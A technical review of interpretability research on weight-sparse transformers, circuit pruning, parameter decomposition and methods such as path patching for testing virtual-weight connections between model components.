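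The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Each output crosses nine layers in a single coordinate of the residual stream.

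The two neurons and the head's key and value have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it might be possible to find this circuit without examples of the task. That is less likely for the circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its main components have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217.

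Understanding the bracket circuit let the researchers predict two of the model's mistakes. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long list should dilute the signal until a nested list looks flat. Both predictions were correct, and the researchers confirmed the effect of long lists in the unpruned model.

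### What single weights do

These circuits cover only a small part of each model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead studied single stored weights on ordinary text and code. The researchers removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs to pick out such tokens. A weight passed if restoring it only at the tokens its program picked out recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. Programs that picked out more than half of all tokens did not count.

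On ten fresh samples of text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models passed reliably, as did 9.6 percent in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. One neuron in the sparse code model responded to numbers. Some of its nine input weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

The true rates may be higher, because the programs could not test for meaning and rarely checked tokens beyond the neighbouring ones. The comparison also favours sparse models, since single weights in dense models have smaller effects that are harder to tell from noise. Even when a weight passes, its description covers only when it matters, not what it computes.

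### Small circuits that the model does not use

Pruning can also find a circuit that works but differs from what the model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks, but only two of them did on the third.

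Drori then tested whether pruning would find circuits that should not exist. After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he". Drori instead pruned for a circuit that predicts "is" for prompts with male names and "when" for prompts with female names. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting the correct pronoun.

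Circuits for sensible tasks could also behave differently from the full model. One pronoun circuit had no queries or keys, so its attention head attended equally to all tokens, although the same head attended strongly to the name in the full model. A node in another circuit detected questions, but not in the full model.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only sentences whose two names differed in gender, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only the "opposite" rule. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right in 81 percent of such sentences.

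Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori's version replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average values, which usually gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Normalisation may also have artificially improved the circuits' performance, because removing most nodes shortens the final vector and normalisation then enlarges whatever remains. Freezing the normalisation scales led to much larger circuits, but they generalised better in only one of the two models tested.

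The sparse model's virtual weights still describe its direct connections exactly, up to the normalisation scale. The risk comes from keeping only a few of them and treating the rest as irrelevant.

### Masking the virtual weights between learned features

In an earlier post, *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), Drori left the language model unchanged and trained sparse connections between learned features. The features came from cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the attention layers. Each table of virtual weights V between an earlier and a later set of features has a mask M of the same shape, made of zeros and ones:

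```
Ṽ        =  M ⊙ V
z_later  =  σ( Σ Ṽ z_earlier )
```

The sum runs over all earlier sets of features, and σ is the activation function. Training adjusts the features and the mask together and penalises each connection that the mask keeps. The mask is the same for every input, so two features are either always or never connected. Attention patterns and normalisation scales still come from the original model.

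Unlike a filter based on co-activation, such a mask can keep inhibitory connections. If removing a connection lets the target fire when it should be silent, the reconstruction gets worse, so training favors keeping that connection. The penalty removes connections that make no difference.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, using 4,096 features per set. The reconstruction error fell as features were allowed more connections, but it stayed high throughout and levelled off above the error of ordinary transcoders and autoencoders. Each layer reads only the approximate outputs of earlier layers, so errors build up even without a mask. Many features never became active, which also happened in ordinary transcoders trained the same way, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy must be lost to make connections sparse.

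Many of the connections made sense, but features often had too many. A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts. One general "of" feature could have replaced those features. Drori expected clear benefits only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature. He had not checked whether the masked connections were easier to read than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders. Memory is another obstacle, because the number of mask entries grows with the square of the number of features.

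### Splitting the weight matrices into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and looks for better units inside its weight matrices. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. Here is a small example with parts A, B and C:

```
             A          B          C
[2  1]  =  [1  0]  +  [0  0]  +  [1  1]
[1  3]     [0  0]     [0  2]     [1  1]
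```

Suppose a matrix is the sum of three parts, where A reads the first coordinate of the input, B reads the second, and C reads their sum. For the input (1, 0), B reads zero, and for (1, −1), C reads 1 − 1 = 0. Removing the part that reads zero changes nothing, so each of these inputs needs only two parts. A matrix can have more parts than dimensions, so the parts can match features in superposition. Many other sets of parts add up to the same matrix, and the method searches for a set in which each input needs as few parts as possible.

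Two versions appeared in 2025, an attribution-based one by Braun and colleagues and a stochastic one by Bushnaq and colleagues. The stochastic version tests whether parts are unnecessary by weakening random combinations of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a newer version, which adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination to weaken. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the researchers found about 10,000 parts that the model uses. The model needs 205 of them for an average token.

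The parts also help explain attention. To account for rotary position embeddings, the researchers calculated a separate weight between each query part and key part for each distance between tokens. One pair had large weights at short distances in several heads. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, so several heads share what looks like the function of a single previous-token head.

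Connections between layers still have to pass through the residual stream. If an earlier matrix has parts u_c v_cᵀ and a later one has parts u_k v_kᵀ, their product is

```
W_later W_earlier  =  Σ_k,c  u_k (v_k · u_c) v_cᵀ
```

The number in brackets is the virtual weight between part c and part k. Thousands of parts share this model's 768-dimensional stream, so unrelated parts will overlap, and the same rank limit applies as for neurons or features. If the model needs fewer parts per token, fewer of these weights matter at once, but the others do not become zero.

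In the adversarial test, a strong enough adversary can also combine random interference from unnecessary parts to change the output, even when the decomposition is reasonable. The researchers traced connections between layers using gradients on individual prompts, so they did not measure how many of the virtual weights between parts are interference.

### Does the description fit the original model?

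Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, object that learned features and sparse training both add a lot of computation and may not be faithful to the original model. For sparse training, the second objection is that an ordinary dense model may not work the same way as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to have high loss on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.93 between their per-token losses, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different seeds. But models with similar losses can still have different mechanisms.

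Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to represent the type of quotation mark in a way that affects its output, but the experiment does not show that it uses the same connections as the sparse model.

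Masked transcoders also describe a substitute for the original model. Drori's training penalises differences between the masked and unmasked versions, to keep the masked one from learning mechanisms that the unmasked one lacks. This penalty would not help if the unmasked transcoder already took shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found such shortcuts in a toy model where the true circuit was known.

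Parameter decomposition stays closest to the original model because its parts, plus a small remainder, add up to the model's own weights. Editing a part therefore edits the model itself. In one test, researchers changed what a single part writes so that the model completed emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. They had picked a favourable case, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples still achieved this with fewer side effects.

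The simplified description is less accurate than the full set of parts. The original model's loss was 2.71, and using all the parts without the remainder raised it to 2.72. Keeping only the parts supposedly needed for each token raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The model's predictions held up fairly well after 20 steps of adversarial search but broke down completely after 160.

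The same researchers ran into Drori's problem when they pruned for single predictions. Ordinary pruning kept only 14 parts for predicting one closing angle bracket, and this circuit failed completely when an adversary chose which of the pruned parts to restore. When they pruned against an adversary, a very similar prediction needed 162 parts.

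## How is a connection read from weights tested in the running model?

A virtual weight is used to predict how much one component directly changes the input of another. Testing this prediction requires removing that one connection while leaving the others intact. Pruning is too coarse for this because it switches whole parts of the model on and off, and editing the parameters generally cannot isolate a single connection.

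### Why one virtual weight cannot be deleted

When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights, they could set a stored number to zero. A virtual weight has no stored number of its own. Take a stream with one dimension, where sources A and B write 2 and 3, and readers P and Q read with weights 1 and 4:

```
         A  B
W_out = [2  3]      W_in = [1]  P      V = [2   3]  P
                           [4]  Q          [8  12]  Q

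A   B
```

Suppose we want to delete only the connection from A to P. Setting A's writing weight to zero also deletes the connection from A to Q, and setting P's reading weight to zero also deletes the connection from B to P. No choice of weights works, because the matrix we want, with rows (0, 3) and (8, 12), has rank two, and a one-dimensional stream allows only matrices of rank one.

A second dimension would be enough for these four units, but real residual streams have far more units per dimension. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer neuron writes a vector of 768 numbers, and 33,792 neurons in later layers read it. If 768 of those readers have linearly independent reading vectors, the writing vector cannot change without changing at least one of their virtual weights.

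The smallest edit that deletes the connection from A to P removes the part of A's writing vector that lies along P's reading vector r_P. This edit changes A's weight to any other reader k by −V_PA (r_k · r_P) / ‖r_P‖², so it also affects readers that resemble P.

*From Detection to Refusal* scales up the output weights of attention heads and neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. Across six models, this raised the average rate of safe responses under an automated attack from 43.2 to 69.7 percent and lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 1.7 percent. The result supports the choice of components, but it cannot show which of their outgoing connections matter, because scaling a component's output changes all its outgoing connections by the same factor.

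### Removing one connection during a run

The alternative is to change what one reader receives while the model runs:

1. Run the model on a text. Record the source's activation z and the normalisation scale σ at the reader.
2. Calculate the source's direct contribution to the reader, z × V / σ.
3. Subtract this amount from the reader's input only. The stream stays as it was, so every other reader still receives the source's full output.
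4. Apply the reader's activation function to the new input and continue the run, letting later components respond.
5. Compare the output or the loss with that of the original run.

In the three-dimensional example, B has virtual weights of −1 to P and 2 to Q. If B's activation is 3, testing its connection to Q means subtracting 6 from Q's input and leaving B's contribution of −3 to P in place. Removing B would delete both contributions and B's effects through other components.

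*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* removes connections in this way to measure how helpful they are. Tokens where a connection's source is inactive need no calculation, because removing the connection there changes nothing.

### Path patching

Subtracting the whole contribution is equivalent to setting the source's activation to zero for one reader only. We could instead replace the activation z with z′, its value on another prompt, which changes that reader's input by (z′ − z) × V / σ. This is a simple case of path patching, which changes the information sent along chosen paths and leaves the others alone.

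Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), their study of indirect object identification. To test a path from one attention head to another, they replaced the first head's output with its value on an altered prompt and froze all the other heads. They saved what the receiving head then computed, inserted it into a fresh run on the original prompt, and measured the change in the logits. MLP layers and normalisation between the two heads were recomputed, so the measured effect can include routes through MLP layers. Testing a virtual weight this way requires freezing the MLP layers too.

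Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with skip connections, this gives

```
output  =  f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ )  +  f₀(x₁)  +  x₀
```

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, one replaces x₃ with a different input and keeps the other three unchanged.

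They used this to check the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, in which the query and value come directly from the tokens and the key comes from a previous-token head. On their scale, 100 percent means the explanation reproduces the loss on every token, and 0 percent means it does no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing. The query, value and key parts scored 49, 64 and 53 percent when tested separately, but only 28 percent together.

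Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads can also read the current token through them. Adding these paths raised the combined score to 49 percent. The original connections were real, but a circuit made only of the most obvious ones left out most of what the heads did.

Patching and ablation can also disagree. Suppose a reader fires when its input exceeds 0.5, and two sources each contribute 1 when active. If both are active, removing either one leaves the reader firing, so neither seems necessary. On a prompt where both are inactive, patching in either one makes the reader fire, so each seems sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two interventions measure different quantities, and constructs cases where each individual patch succeeds although no individual ablation has an effect.

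### What the circuit-tracing figures test

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Adding all its vectors during a run could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter the MLP output at layer 3. So they calculated the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and held them at those values. Only the layers after this range could respond, and attention patterns stayed fixed.

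Under these conditions, a direct connection is almost certain to pass the test, because the prediction and the experiment use the same writing vector, reading vector and attention patterns. If the range ends at the target's layer, the two must agree. The experiments therefore mainly test indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A weakens C when A excites B and B excites C.

Such a test on 20 prompts produced the correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the measured effect of removing a feature. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, and it was calculated ignoring the signs of both quantities. The graph is fairly good at predicting which features will respond most, but 0.72 does not measure how well it predicts the size or direction of the response.

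A second test did measure size and direction. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the frozen model that the graph describes, then compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared length of the effect in the original model, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this distance would come from direction rather than size.

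The predicted sizes of effects became very wrong as errors compounded over later layers, especially with larger sets of features. A graph can therefore be reliable for effects over the next few layers but unreliable for effects many layers away.

An addition example shows how a prediction can be roughly right. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

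### When the weight is right but the prediction is wrong

A virtual weight can be correct while the effect expected from it never appears. The main causes leave different traces:

| Cause | What a test shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source never fires with the reader | Removing a positive weight changes nothing; removing a negative one may let the reader fire | Test texts where the source fires, even if the reader does not |
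| The reader stays below its threshold | Its input changes as predicted, but its output stays at zero | Record the reader's input as well as its output |
| Normalisation rescales the stream | Removing the source also affects readers to which it has a weight of zero | Repeat with the scales frozen |
| Attention patterns shift | Heads carry different information after the change | Repeat with the patterns frozen |
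| Later components compensate | The reader changes as predicted, but the logits change less than expected | Measure how the contributions of later components change |

When researchers remove a component, later components often seem to make up for it, which researchers have called self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that these later components were already opposing the removed one, so removing it also removes the cause of their opposition.

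Researchers gave four open models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their values for the true and false statements, and measured the contributions of 81 later units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. If a unit switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay constant at first and then jump.

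Of the 81 units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the core neurons' signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at intermediate settings with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation examined.

This experiment is also a rare case where weights are compared directly with measured effects. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine between the core neurons' writing vectors and each unit's reading weights, relative to random readers in the same layer. This relative cosine had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the unit's response, and of 0.55 to 0.82 within single models. The weights therefore predicted which units would respond strongly, but not the sign or exact strength of the response. They predicted each unit's effect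 in the unmodified model about equally well, so part of the correlation may reflect which units matter for the task in general.

The same work shows why zero can be a poor replacement value. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Replacing both activations with their midpoint, 5, removes the difference between them. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement puts it 5 below the midpoint, while the false statement's activation is only 1 below. For a single connection, setting the activation to 0 subtracts 6V, which removes a large constant that the reader's bias may have been offsetting. Setting it to the midpoint subtracts V, which removes only the part that distinguishes the statements.

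### Tests of whole components and circuits

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, then run the base model on the same prompt. The component scores highly if the copy moves the base model's internal state towards a direction that represents following the instruction.

For an instruction to answer in capital letters, copying weights picked out mostly neurons in early layers, while copying activations picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Removing those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The heads therefore seem to pass on a signal that the neurons help create.

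Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute, but its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with those from the full test by only 80 percent in the smaller model and 49 percent in the larger. Sun and colleagues also replace a neuron's reading and writing weights together, which changes all its virtual weights. The method can therefore help locate where training stored an ability, but not the individual connections that use it.

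A component or circuit can also pass an ablation test without being specific to the task. The neuron circuits of Li and Subramani were specific to their tasks but varied between examples. For six tasks in five models, they also built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers. The table compares the two kinds under two ways of scoring units, EAP-IG and RelP. A unit recurs if the method selects it for at least half of a task's examples, and the last column compares removing a task's own circuit with removing another task's:

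| Units | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (EAP-IG, RelP) | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit (EAP-IG, RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent, but they consisted largely of MLP layers that many tasks need. Circuits also depended on the scoring method. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined members, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56 percent. A connection that matters in one circuit may therefore be missing from another circuit for the same task.

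### An order of checks

Someone who has found a promising virtual weight could test it in this order, starting with the checks that need the least computation:

1. Fold in the normalisation gain and compare the weight with others between the same two layers, to see whether it stands out from chance overlaps.
2. Find texts where the source is active. Keep negative weights even if the reader never fires on those texts.
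3. Remove only this connection and record the reader's input and output. The change in input checks the calculation, and the change in output shows whether the reader responds.
4. Repeat with the source's activation from a closely matched prompt instead of zero.
5. Let attention, normalisation and later components respond, then freeze them one at a time to find out where the prediction fails.
6. Measure the effect on the model's output over many examples, and compare it with the effect of removing similar-sized connections and with the effect on unrelated tasks.
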